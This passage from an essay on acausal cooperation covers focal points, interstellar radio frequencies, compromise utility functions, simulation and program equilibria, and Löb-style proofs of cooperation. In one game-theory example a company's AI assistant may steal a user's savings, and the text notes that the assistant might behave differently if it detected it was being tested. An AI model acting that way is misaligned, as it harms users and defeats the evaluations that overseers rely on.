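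Focal points can surprise even the person who designs the problem. Schelling wrote another version of the ballot in which two candidates tied for the lead, and he expected his respondents to fail to agree on one. Sixteen of 18 voted for Jones, apparently because his name came earlier in the list. Wolff (2017) ran six experiments to find out which options people notice in a hide-and-seek game with hiding places labeled A, B, A and A. An earlier explanation of the game assumed that the A in the middle stands out least. Wolff objects that this A is also unique in its own way, and his evidence suggests that people notice it more than the A at the end.

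People might also match because they have similar tastes. To separate the two explanations, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared people who could give any answer with people who were trying to match a stranger. Those trying to match did so more often. Someone free to name any year might write the year of her birth, but the current year is a better choice if she has to match a person whose age she doesn't know.

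### When the players prefer different matches

Schelling also gave his respondents problems in which both sides wanted to match but preferred different answers. In one, players A and B each say heads or tails. If both say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both say tails, the amounts are reversed, and if they differ, neither gets anything. Sixteen of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's said heads. Many B's accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to say heads.

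Schelling concludes that the need to agree overrides the conflict, but his figures also show that the conflict made matching less common. A random A and a random B would match about 58 per cent of the time with these answers, compared with about 75 per cent when both sides had the same prize. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* that even small differences in payoff can make matching fail.

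The level-k reasoning described earlier shows how this could happen. If A thinks B is equally likely to say either word, she should say heads, and by the same reasoning B should say tails. If each thinks one step further and switches to match the word they expect from the other, A says tails and B says heads, so they fail to match in both cases.

Details that don't affect the payoffs can also change which answer is focal. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must pay $25 in tax between them, and each must propose a share without consulting the other. Five of the six people with the higher income and seven of the ten with the lower one chose $15 and $10, in proportion to income. But the problem is equivalent to each person paying $25 and the two then dividing a refund of $25. When Schelling asked people to divide $100 without mentioning incomes, 36 of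 40 claimed exactly half. Two civilisations that see the same problem in different terms may therefore find different answers obvious.

### Two explanations of matching

On one account, a player guesses which option others will notice and chooses it. She assumes that some people say the first thing that comes to mind and that others anticipate this. If players are trying to name the same side of a coin, and heads comes to mind slightly more often than tails, everyone who thinks about it has a reason to say heads.

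The other account is *team reasoning*, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect of the others?" She looks for the rule that would work best if everyone followed it, and does her part. In Sugden's version, she also needs reason to expect the others to do theirs.

The two accounts can give different predictions. Suppose two people must meet on a map with three identical houses and one crossroads, and that people who don't think about it go to a house nine times in ten, choosing each house equally often. A player who expects this should go to a house, since she has a 30 per cent chance of meeting someone at each house and a 10 per cent chance at the crossroads. Anyone who anticipates her reasoning should go to a house too. A team reasoner goes to the crossroads, because two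 people who follow the rule "go to the crossroads" always meet, while two who follow the rule "go to a house" meet only one time in three.

When Schelling gave people maps with many houses and one crossroads, they tended to go to the crossroads, as team reasoning predicts. But he points out that the crossroads may also be more noticeable because it is the only one, in which case the first account would predict the same choice.

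Team reasoning is the more hopeful account for someone predicting an unseen agent, such as an alien. She might be able to work out which rule would serve everyone best, even if she has no idea what catches the alien's attention. However, Bacharach emphasised that players can only use distinctions they have noticed, so a rule that refers to a crossroads is useless if the alien has no concept of one.

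Team reasoning resembles superrationality, but it is easier to justify in a game like this than in the donation game. Once a player expects the other to go to the crossroads, going there is also her best choice by ordinary causal reasoning. Oesterheld similarly argues that although correlation between the players makes matching more likely, a player who expects others to choose the focal point should choose it even without correlation.

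### Choosing a radio frequency

Astronomers have faced a matching problem of this kind since 1959. A distant civilisation trying to attract attention by radio would have to choose a frequency before anyone replied, and listeners have to choose which frequency to listen on. Both want to match, but neither can consult the other. The sender is not a counterpart in the strict sense, because it can affect the listener.

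In *Searching for Interstellar Communications* (1959), the physicists Cocconi and Morrison argued for a search near 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which hydrogen atoms naturally emit radio waves. Hydrogen is the most common element in the universe, so any civilisation with radio astronomy would know this frequency. The following year, Frank Drake pointed a telescope at two nearby stars and listened near it.

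Other researchers soon proposed frequencies that were just as obvious. Some multiplied the hydrogen frequency by 2, which gives 2,841 MHz, or by π, which gives 4,462 MHz, to avoid the natural emission and show that the signal was artificial. The engineer Bernard Oliver favoured the band between the lines of hydrogen (H) and hydroxyl (OH), because the two together make water. Each proposal has a good argument behind it, but a sender and a listener who are convinced by different ones will miss each other.

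The astronomer Jason Wright has proposed choosing a radio frequency using natural units, which physicists construct from constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity. These units don't depend on any species' choice of metre or second, but they still leave room for different choices. The natural unit of time is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which gives a frequency of about 1.9 × 10⁴³ cycles per second, far too high for any radio. One way to reduce it is to divide repeatedly by 137, roughly the inverse of the fine-structure constant, a pure number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Sixteen divisions give about 1,200 MHz, or about 480 MHz if the sender builds the unit of time from Planck's constant without first dividing that constant by 2π.

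Two civilisations that agree on the hydrogen line must still account for motion, which changes the frequency a listener receives. A relative speed of 30 kilometres a second, about the Earth's orbital speed, shifts the line by 0.14 MHz. The sender must decide whether to correct for its planet's motion, its star's motion, or both, and the listener must guess which it chose.

Listeners can partly avoid the problem by monitoring many frequencies at once, but an agent that spends its resources on one compromise can't use those same resources to try the others.

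### What unseen partners could treat as obvious

Many focal points on Earth are conventions. Drivers keep to the right in some countries and to the left in others, and either works if everyone does the same. Oesterheld notes that such conventions aren't available between universes. He compares the situation to meeting a member of an unknown society in a narrow alley, where you may have no way to decide which side to pass on.

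Agents can still coordinate by using features that every party can find in the problem itself. Oesterheld illustrates this with a variant of the Platonia Dilemma in which exactly five of the twenty players must reply for those five to win a billion dollars each. The best shared random policy is for each player to reply with probability 1/4, which produces exactly five replies about 20 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that each player's letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If everyone decides before looking that numbers 1 to 5 will reply, they succeed every time. Any other set of five numbers would work as well, but players are much more likely to independently choose 1 to 5 than 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12.

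Civilisations in different galaxies have no such numbers, but they may still need to coordinate if some of them want something to happen at least once. For example, an agent might want someone to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, and not care about further proofs. If every civilisation worked on it, they would duplicate effort, and if none did, it would stay unsolved. The best shared policy may therefore be for each to decide at random whether to try.

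### How two well-meaning agents can miss each other

Agents with different goals also have to settle on the same compromise. Suppose agents A and B, which cannot observe each other, can together bring about either a lopsided compromise, worth 10 to A and 2 to B, or an even one, worth 5 to each. If they aim at different compromises, both get 0.

| Compromise | Worth to A | Worth to B | Sum | Product |
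|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |

If one agent compares sums and the other compares products, the first aims at the lopsided compromise and the second at the even one. Neither gets anything, even though both are willing to compromise, because they chose different options.

A and B would both do better by following the same rule, whichever it is, than by choosing at random. Random choices match half the time, so A expects 3.75 and B expects 1.75. A gets 5 under the compromise it likes less, and B gets 2 under the one it likes less.

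In the usual model of ECL, contributions from different places add up, so agents who aim at different compromises don't end up with nothing. But they still lose something if they give the goals different weights from one another. Suppose each of two agents can produce either 10 units for itself or 11 for the other. If both give their own goals double weight, each gets 10, but if both weigh all goals equally, each gets 11. Treutlein proves more generally that if each agent can trade off one goal against another smoothly, and any two of them maximise differently weighted sums, then other choices would make someone better off at nobody's expense.

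### Oesterheld's weighted sum

Oesterheld recommends that all the cooperators adopt the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of their individual ones:

*U*\* = λ₁*U*₁ + λ₂*U*₂ + … + λₙ*U*ₙ.

He supports this with a theorem that goes back to Harsanyi. If a compromise function ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every agent does, and both the function and the agents' preferences meet the usual standards of consistency, then the function must be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights λ, and the outcome can depend on them. With equal weights, the lopsided compromise wins 12 to 10, but if B's weight is doubled, the even one wins 15 to 14.

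Utility has no natural unit, so equal weights are not neutral. Multiplying all of B's figures by ten doesn't change what B prefers or would choose, but it does change which compromise has the larger sum. The lopsided one is now worth 10 + 20 = 30 and the even one 5 + 50 = 55.

One remedy is to rescale every agent's utility so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. Oesterheld objects that this can heavily favour some agents. He imagines one agent who cares most about a state that is hardly ever attainable, and another who only divides outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions would change the first agent's utility only slightly but could move the second's from 0 to 1, so the compromise would nearly always serve the second agent, and the first would have little reason to join.

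Another remedy is to give every utility function the same variance, a measure of how widely its values spread. Oesterheld considers this promising because, under certain assumptions, it gives all agents equal voting power. Treutlein offers a counterexample with two players and four possible outcomes, worth (0, 0), (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). Without a compromise they get (0, 0). Both players' utilities already have the same variance, so the rule weighs them equally and selects (−1, 3), which has the largest sum. The first player would lose 1 and so would do better to refuse the compromise.

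Oesterheld himself suggests setting the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. This still involves comparing gains between agents, but he argues that a mistake matters less here because everyone still gains something, even though the gains may be uneven.

Such weights don't always exist. In Oesterheld's cake problem, three players with different tastes own strawberry and vanilla cakes, and can send pieces to one another but can't communicate. Under a weighted sum, each flavour goes entirely to the player with the highest weighted value for it. With two flavours and three players, somebody gets no cake unless there is a tie, and in a tie the sum doesn't determine who should get the cake.

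### Treutlein's case for the Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards. He favours the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of everyone's gains:

(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*x*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

Here *x* is an agent's utility from the compromise, and *d*, the *disagreement point*, is its utility without one. Multiplying B's utilities by ten changes the products in the earlier example from 20 and 25 to 200 and 250, so the even compromise still has the larger product. Two agents can therefore apply the rule without agreeing on how to compare their utilities.

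The product also gives a definite answer in the cake problem. Measuring each player's gain in the units that the tastes below imply, it yields this division:

| Player | Owns | Value of strawberry : vanilla | Ends up with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 : 2 | 2.42 vanilla | 1.83 |
| 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 : 1 | 1.67 strawberry | 3.67 |
| 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 : 1 | 0.33 strawberry, 1.58 vanilla | 0.92 |

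Treutlein thinks agents elsewhere might settle on the Nash solution because it is simple and several plausible sets of requirements lead to it. For example, it is the only rule that selects an option where no agent could gain without another losing, doesn't depend on the units of utility, treats the agents alike, and keeps the same answer if options it didn't select become unavailable. In models of ordinary haggling, where players take turns making offers, the outcome also approaches the Nash solution as the risk of talks breaking down at each step shrinks to zero.

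The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, the best-known rival to the Nash solution, gives every agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Treutlein finds the requirements used to justify it more contrived when there are many agents. He also considers three players, two of whom share a goal, dividing one unit of surplus. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the shared goal half the surplus, while the Nash solution gives it two thirds. Treutlein thinks two thirds is right because two of the three players hold that goal. But the Nash solution then depends on how one counts agents, so two civilisations that count differently could both apply it and reach different compromises.

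As further evidence, Treutlein reports that Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival, though he concedes that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain some of this. What human economists study is also weak evidence about what economists elsewhere study. Treutlein describes the underlying argument, that agents looking for plausible requirements will find the same ones, as a judgement of psychological plausibility rather than a result in game theory.

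Agents who share the Nash rule can still assume different disagreement points, which are the payoffs they would get without a compromise. If A would get 4 and B would get 0, the product of their gains is 6 × 2 = 12 for the lopsided compromise and 1 × 5 = 5 for the even one, so the Nash rule selects the lopsided one. In ECL nobody negotiates, and Treutlein finds it unclear what should count as the outcome of failed talks. It could be the outcome when everyone pursues their own goals, or when everyone carries out the threat that would most improve their bargaining position.

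Agreeing on the outcome may not settle who does what either. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two players can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and the Nash solution gives 1 to each. They reach it if both produce (0.5, 0.5), or if one produces (2, −1) and the other (−1, 2). If one produces (2, −1) and the other (0.5, 0.5), the total is (2.5, −0.5), which leaves one of them worse off than with no compromise. Treutlein suggests the symmetrical choice, (0.5, 0.5), as a focal point, and expects such cases to be rare because both players must be able to trade one goal for the other at exactly the same constant rate.

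The two proposals are closer than the contrast between sums and products suggests. If no agent can do better without another doing worse, the outcome also maximises some weighted sum, so Treutlein's cooperators could maximise one too. He and Oesterheld disagree mainly about how to find the weights.

### Rules that suit the agents who choose them

In the example of the two compromises, A gains from comparing sums and B from comparing products, and each may sincerely find its own rule more natural. The Center on Long-Term Risk post that introduced the Straightforwardists calls mistakes like theirs *superrationalizing*, where agents choose a rule for reasons their partners don't share. The Complicatedists, whose unusual aims are easy to overlook, make the same mistake in the other direction. They take special care of an even more obscure group, hoping that agents with popular aims will do the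 same for them.

Agents could avoid some of this bias by choosing a rule before they know whom it favours. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will share control of a cake machine tomorrow. One gets a utility of 2 from each unit of strawberry cake and 1 from each unit of vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will be able to take one unit of cake or send 1.2 units to the other, but neither knows yet which flavour the machine makes. If they commit today to giving both utility functions equal weight, whoever prefers the flavour gets all 2.2 units. If they wait until they know the flavour and then adjust the weights so that both gain, each gets 1.2 units. If the two flavours are equally likely, each agent expects a utility of 2.2 from committing today and only 1.8 from waiting.

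Civilisations that never communicate can't arrange to choose their weights at the same stage of knowledge, so one might choose before learning something another already knows. Oesterheld doubts that the weights would change much once agents have allowed for a few basic factors. A civilisation that loses from a set of weights at home may gain from the same weights elsewhere, and it would need reliable knowledge of the whole universe to tell which effect is larger.

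## Simulating the other agent or proving what it will do

A predictor with a working copy of her counterpart could put the copy in the counterpart's situation and see what it chose, rather than guess which options the counterpart finds obvious. Because people can't read each other's minds, game theorists have studied this kind of prediction mainly for computer programs, which can read each other's source code.

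### Paying to simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds one option to an ordinary two-player game. The first player may simulate the second, which subtracts a fixed amount from her payoff. If she does, she learns exactly what he will do and makes her best reply. He can't tell whether she has simulated him.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble can instruct it to steal the whole $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can have a programmer test the assistant first. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

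| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the third row, Bobble would probably defect, so Alice walks out and neither earns anything. That equilibrium still exists when she can simulate, but there is now a better one in which both sides randomise:

- **Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time.** Compared with trusting blindly, simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 whenever Bobble defects. At 7 per cent, the cost equals the expected saving, so she is willing to do either.
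- **Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly.** Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets $150,000 one time in six, which is also worth $25,000.

Alice then makes $16,250 on average, and Bobble makes $25,000.

Cheaper simulation doesn't make Alice simulate more often. If a simulation cost $1,000, she would still run one five times in six, because that rate makes Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble, however, would defect only 1 per cent of the time. If a simulation cost more than $20,000, Alice would never run one.

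Kovařík and colleagues prove that when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players, provided it takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can leave both worse off. Suppose two people could profit from starting a business together, but one of them would choose the password that protects the money. If the other can simulate his choice, she can learn the password and steal the money, so he refuses to start the business and neither of them profits.

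Simulation can even hurt the player who uses it. Suppose Ann chooses Up or Down and Ben chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs, Ann's first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ben does better with Left whatever Ann does, so he chooses Left, and she chooses Down and gets 2. If she can simulate him for free, there is a second equilibrium in which he chooses Right, and she finds this out, replies with Up and gets only 1.

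In the donation game, defecting is dominant, meaning that an agent does better by defecting whatever its counterpart does. Simulating the counterpart doesn't change this, so even an agent that can predict its counterpart perfectly needs some other reason to return a favour.

### Players who randomise unpredictably

The 2023 model assumes that a simulation predicts even the other player's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who learns only the probabilities of those choices. If a robot plays rock, paper, scissors at random, someone who could predict each move would always win, but knowing only that each option has a one-in-three chance doesn't help.

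In one trust game, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot either makes a profit of $20,000 for each of them or steals her money. She can simulate the robot for $2,000. If the robot always cooperates, Bob can do better by using one that steals 1 per cent of the time, since Alice would still trust it after simulating it. He can keep lowering the cooperation rate to 83.3 per cent, where her expected gain from trusting the robot is zero. Simulating then can't earn back the $2,000, so she doesn't do it. This returns the players to the original game without simulation, in which Alice doesn't lend.

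Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose a safer arrangement would earn each of them $10,000 and limit any theft to $25,000. If Alice simulates Bob's robot and finds that it cooperates less than 88.2 per cent of the time, she will prefer the safer arrangement. That would cost Bob money, so he has a reason not to let the robot's cooperation rate fall below 88.2 per cent. In equilibrium, he uses a robot with exactly that rate 92 per cent of the time and one that always steals 8 per cent of the time. Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise chooses partial trust. With these payoffs, she makes about $3,400 on average and Bob makes about $17,000.

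Someone hoping for help from billions of distant civilisations only needs to know how often they cooperate, so her forecast could still be accurate if their individual choices were random. But each civilisation might reason as Bob does and cooperate only as often as it must to keep the others helping.

### Why mutual simulation doesn't end by itself

Alice simulates Bob's robot, but the robot doesn't simulate her. Two counterparts would each have to simulate the other. Game theorists study this problem in *program games*, where each player submits a program that plays for them and can read the other program's source code. The interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) uses a simple game in which each program either cooperates, which gives the other player $3, or defects, which gives its own player $1. Each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and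 a lone defector gets $4.

The earliest programs for such games cooperated only with exact copies of themselves. If one player submits a program like this, the other can't do better than submit the same program, because any other program would earn at most $1. But if one player adds an extra space to the code, both programs defect. Looking for particular words in the other program's code is no safer. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which he thinks the winning program contained the words other programs were looking for but still defected.

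A program can avoid these problems by responding to what the other program does instead of how it is written. The obvious rule is to run the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, they get stuck in the circle described earlier, because A runs B, which runs A again, and neither ever makes a choice.

The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids an endless chain of simulations by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The last program to run cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. If ε is 5 per cent, there are 20 runs on average, counting the first.

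This program also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. The opponent therefore expects to earn

(1 − *p*) + 3 × [ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*

dollars, which increases with *p* as long as ε is less than 2/3. With ε at 5 per cent, an opponent that always defects earns $1.15, and one that always cooperates earns $3.

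The program resembles *tit for tat*, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Oesterheld shows how to turn other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, as long as they respond only to the last move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) presents programs that can sustain a much wider range of outcomes. But it also proves that simulation can't sustain everything that exact-copy programs can unless both programs have access to the same source of randomness, which two civilisations beyond each other's horizon don't have.

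Filan finds it sad that Oesterheld's program cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since it could safely defect. It would also cooperate with a rock that had "cooperate" written on it. Oesterheld answers that exploiting a simple cooperator isn't always safe, because its author may have chosen it at random from a set of programs, some of which check how their opponents treat simple cooperators. A predictor would therefore need some view of who made the other agent and why, which it could only guess for a distant civilisation.

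### Cooperation by proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) use proof instead of simulation. Their basic program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects otherwise.

*Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, lets two such programs avoid the same endless circle, even though each has to prove something about what the other can prove. The theorem says that for any statement P, if you can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", you can also prove P. This means that a system of mathematics can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself, so it generally can't prove that everything it proves is true.

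Call the two programs A and B, and let P be the statement "A and B both cooperate". The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then there is a proof that B cooperates and a proof that A cooperates.
2. A is searching for a proof that B cooperates, so it finds one and cooperates. B does the same with the proof about A.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on how the programs work, so they amount to a proof of this "if" statement.
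4. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable.
5. Each program finds its proof, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P is true", and assume, as the theorem requires, that we can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Now suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and from these two facts it can prove P, so P is true by our assumption. We have shown that if S is provable, P is true. This is S itself, so we have proved S. S is therefore provable, and P follows.

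The same argument also works for bad outcomes. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other will defect, then defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. The same steps show that both will defect. As Oesterheld tells Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in this argument, so the programs have to look for a proof of the good outcome. Filan compares this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy.

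No real program can search through every possible proof. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved that a version of Löb's theorem still holds if each program considers only proofs up to a certain length. The two programs can have different limits, provided both are high enough. If the limits are too low for either program to complete a proof, both defect. Critch's result covers the basic program. Barasz and colleagues also study a wider family of programs, and according to a note added to their paper in 2021, nobody had yet proved bounded versions of its results.

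Programs that use proofs and programs that use simulation can also cooperate with each other. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld compares several such programs. One cooperates if it can prove that "if I cooperate, the other program will cooperate". This is easy to prove about his simulating program, which either cooperates outright or simulates its opponent and copies the result. Both programs therefore cooperate. Another program in the note cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would usually defect against a program that always defects, so it doesn't cooperate with a program that always cooperates.

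Proving what another agent will do can be hard even with its source code. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Filan sees the proofs as a stand-in for good beliefs that two agents have about each other. He hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, but he doesn't know whether it does.

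### Beliefs that include agents with beliefs about you

An agent without access to the other's program can still assign probabilities to the programs the other might be using. In a repeated game, it can learn from what it sees, as long as it gave the other's actual policy a probability above zero at the start. Its beliefs are then said to contain a *grain of truth*. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth and each player always makes its best reply, they eventually play something close to an equilibrium.

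It is difficult to give every player a grain of truth because the others are also working out their best replies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the donation game but for two players. If each player believes the other will cooperate until some date or until the first defection, and then defect forever, the best reply is a policy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs include what the other will actually do. But if the players also consider tit for tat, the best reply may no longer be among the policies they consider, so each may give no probability to what the other does.

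An agent that calculates the best reply to every agent it considers possible usually has to be more powerful than all of them. Two such agents therefore usually can't include each other among the possibilities, because each would have to be more powerful than the other.

Leike and colleagues avoid this with an imaginary device called a *reflective oracle*, which an agent can use to find out whether a given program has more than, say, a 50 per cent chance of answering 1. The program may also consult the oracle, so someone could write a program that queries the oracle about whether its own answer is more likely to be 0 or 1, and then gives the other one. Any fixed reply from the oracle would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases, so it replies 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program then does the same, and there is no contradiction.

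This oracle makes it possible to construct a set of policies that includes every policy a computer could follow and the best replies to beliefs about the whole set. An agent's beliefs can therefore cover other agents that are modelling it. No computer can calculate the oracle's answers exactly, but a program can produce estimates that eventually get as close as you like. Nobody can tell how close the estimates are at any given moment.

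An agent that doesn't know the rules of the game and always does what looks best may never try the options that would correct its mistakes, particularly if a wrong move could do permanent damage. Leike and colleagues therefore use agents that sometimes choose a possible environment at random, weighted by how likely they think it is, and act for a while as if it were the real one. They prove that these agents eventually play something close to an equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this approach, proving convergence first for repeated games whose rules the players know and then for games whose rules they have to learn.

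None of this guarantees cooperation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, points out that always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

The results are also much less useful for predicting an agent nobody can observe, because they rely on players correcting their beliefs over repeated rounds.

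### When nobody hands over the program

Alice could simulate the assistant because Bobble gave her its code. Even then, Bobble might have given her fake code or changed the program afterwards, and the assistant might have behaved differently if it could tell it was being tested. Nobody can give a predictor the code of a civilisation beyond the horizon, so she can only invent a type of civilisation, simulate it, and weight the result by the probability that her counterpart is of that type. Even if the simulation perfectly predicted what such a civilisation would do, it wouldn't help her find out whether one exists.

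Mutual simulation makes this worse, because there are more models to get wrong. Suppose both agents use Oesterheld's program with ε at 5 per cent, and each nested model has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake. The chance that the whole chain is free of serious mistakes is then

0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.95 × 0.9),

or about 34 per cent. Raising ε to 50 per cent increases this to 91 per cent, because the chain is much shorter. But an opponent that always defects would then earn $2.50 instead of $1.15, so it would have much less to gain by cooperating. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent either. If she misunderstands how aliens think about humans, she will repeat the same mistake all the way down the chain.

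She may also be unable to run the model. A civilisation with one planet's computers can't fully simulate one that uses a whole galaxy's. It could run a simplified version, but that version might leave out whatever determines the other civilisation's choice.

Proof can sometimes get around this limit. Suppose a program calculates a quadrillion digits of π, ignores the result and cooperates. A small computer might never finish running it, but anyone who reads the code can see that it will cooperate. Critch's result about proofs of limited length also holds when one program can search much further for a proof than the other. But in both cases the weaker agent needs to see the other's code, or at least know enough about it to prove what the other will do.

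If only the stronger agent can simulate the other, prediction is one-way, as in Newcomb's Problem. The weaker agent then only has to know how the stronger one will respond to what it sees in the simulation, not everything it thinks. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, when simulating adds to the simulator's payoff, the simulator always does it, so the simulated player in effect chooses first. Choosing first helps the weaker agent in a trust game, but in the donation game a stronger agent that makes its best reply will defect, so the weaker agent has to rely on the stronger one copying what it sees instead.

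The stronger agent may not have much reason to do that, because a weak partner has little to offer. It might still cooperate if it thinks it could be the weaker party in other such pairings.

### Critch's case for reasoning about norms

In many stories about acausal trade, one civilisation simulates another, which simulates the first, and so on, until they agree. In his essay *Acausal normalcy*, Critch argues that this is an inefficient way to cooperate. Arguments and proofs about other agents can refer to themselves without going on for ever, so they need much less computing power than nested simulations.

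He also thinks that trading with one civilisation at a time is inefficient, and that it would be better to work out what distant civilisations in general value, since many of them could then reciprocate at the same time. Civilisations could also agree on norms, with each having some say in what they are. Critch thinks humans have long been doing something roughly like this under the name of moral philosophy.

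He illustrates the logic with *Payor's Lemma*, which is simpler than Löb's theorem because it doesn't need a sentence that refers to itself. Let X be the statement "everyone follows the norm". Suppose it is provable that everyone will follow the norm if they can prove the following claim: "if X is provable, then X is true". The reasoning is short:

1. If X is provable, the claim is provable too, because "if X is provable, then X is true" follows from X.
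2. Everyone then follows the norm, by our assumption. So if X is provable, X is true.
3. That is the claim itself, and we have just proved it. By our assumption, everyone follows the norm.

Critch suggests that norms about respecting boundaries are likely to be common among civilisations. Boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders, and respecting one means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. For example, an alien civilisation should get our consent before visiting Earth. He thinks such norms are widespread because living things need boundaries to exist. He leaves the full argument for another time and says he can't give a complete account of which human values are common elsewhere.

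Critch is right that reasoning can take less computation than simulation, but the lemma doesn't help a predictor choose a norm. If X were "everyone paints their moons blue", the argument would still be valid as long as everyone met its condition. The hard part is finding out whether they do. Someone can check a program by reading its code, but for distant civilisations Critch relies on a judgement about which norms thoughtful agents would accept, which is the same kind of judgement as those about far values and focal points.

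Another objection is that a civilisation using reasoning alone may find too few partners if it cooperates only with agents who already reason as it does. Simulation could in principle add some others, because an agent that simulates its partners and copies their choices gives them a reason to cooperate even if they think differently. But this advantage is small in practice, since a civilisation that knows too little about an agent to reason about its choices probably knows too little to simulate it.

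Boundary norms may also be less universal than they look, since a civilisation of colonies might protect the colony but not its individual members. Nobody on Earth can trespass on a civilisation beyond the horizon, so respecting boundaries here benefits that civilisation only if it cares how people on Earth treat one another.

### When the answer depends on invented details

A predictor can test her model of a single agent the same way she would test a list of types, by changing it and seeing whether her conclusions change. Suppose she models her counterpart as an agent that searches for proofs of up to 10,000 characters. The model finds a proof that she will cooperate, so it cooperates. She then lowers the limit to 5,000 characters, and the model finds no proof and defects. Because she made up both limits and has no reason to prefer either, her first result isn't evidence of what her counterpart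 will do.

She can also change the other details she invented, such as the value of ε or whether the counterpart looks first for proof of cooperation or proof of defection. If the model cooperates whatever she changes, the result must come from something all the versions share. That may be the fact that they all search for proofs, and she would need some other reason to believe that her counterpart does.

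## Measuring how much your own choice tells you about theirs

A predictor who has no trustworthy model of her counterpart can still treat her own choice as some evidence of the other's if the two reason alike. An evidential decision theorist will cooperate if that evidence is strong enough, and the payoffs determine how strong it must be.

### The threshold in the donation game

The *dependence* between two players is a difference between two conditional probabilities:

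δ = P(the other sends C | she sends C) − P(the other sends C | she sends D).

The measure is 1 between exact copies, 0 between players whose choices are unrelated, and −1 between players who always make opposite choices.

In the donation game, each C she receives from another player is worth $2 to her, and sending D is worth $5. If δ is the same for all nineteen others, sending C instead of D raises the number of Cs she should expect by 19δ, which is worth 38δ dollars. She should send C if that is more than $5, which requires δ to be above about 0.13. Suppose each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of sending C if she does and a 40 per cent chance if she doesn't. Sending C is then worth $22.80 to her and sending D $20.20. If the chances are 55 and 45 per cent, sending C is worth $20.90 and sending D $22.10.

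Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so a player can expect most of the others to defect and still have a reason to cooperate. If each of them has a 20 per cent chance of sending C when she sends C, and no chance when she sends D, then C is worth $7.60 to her and D is worth $5.

The dependence can also vary from player to player, as long as her C is evidence of more than two and a half extra Cs in total. Three near-copies among sixteen strangers would be enough, but two would not.

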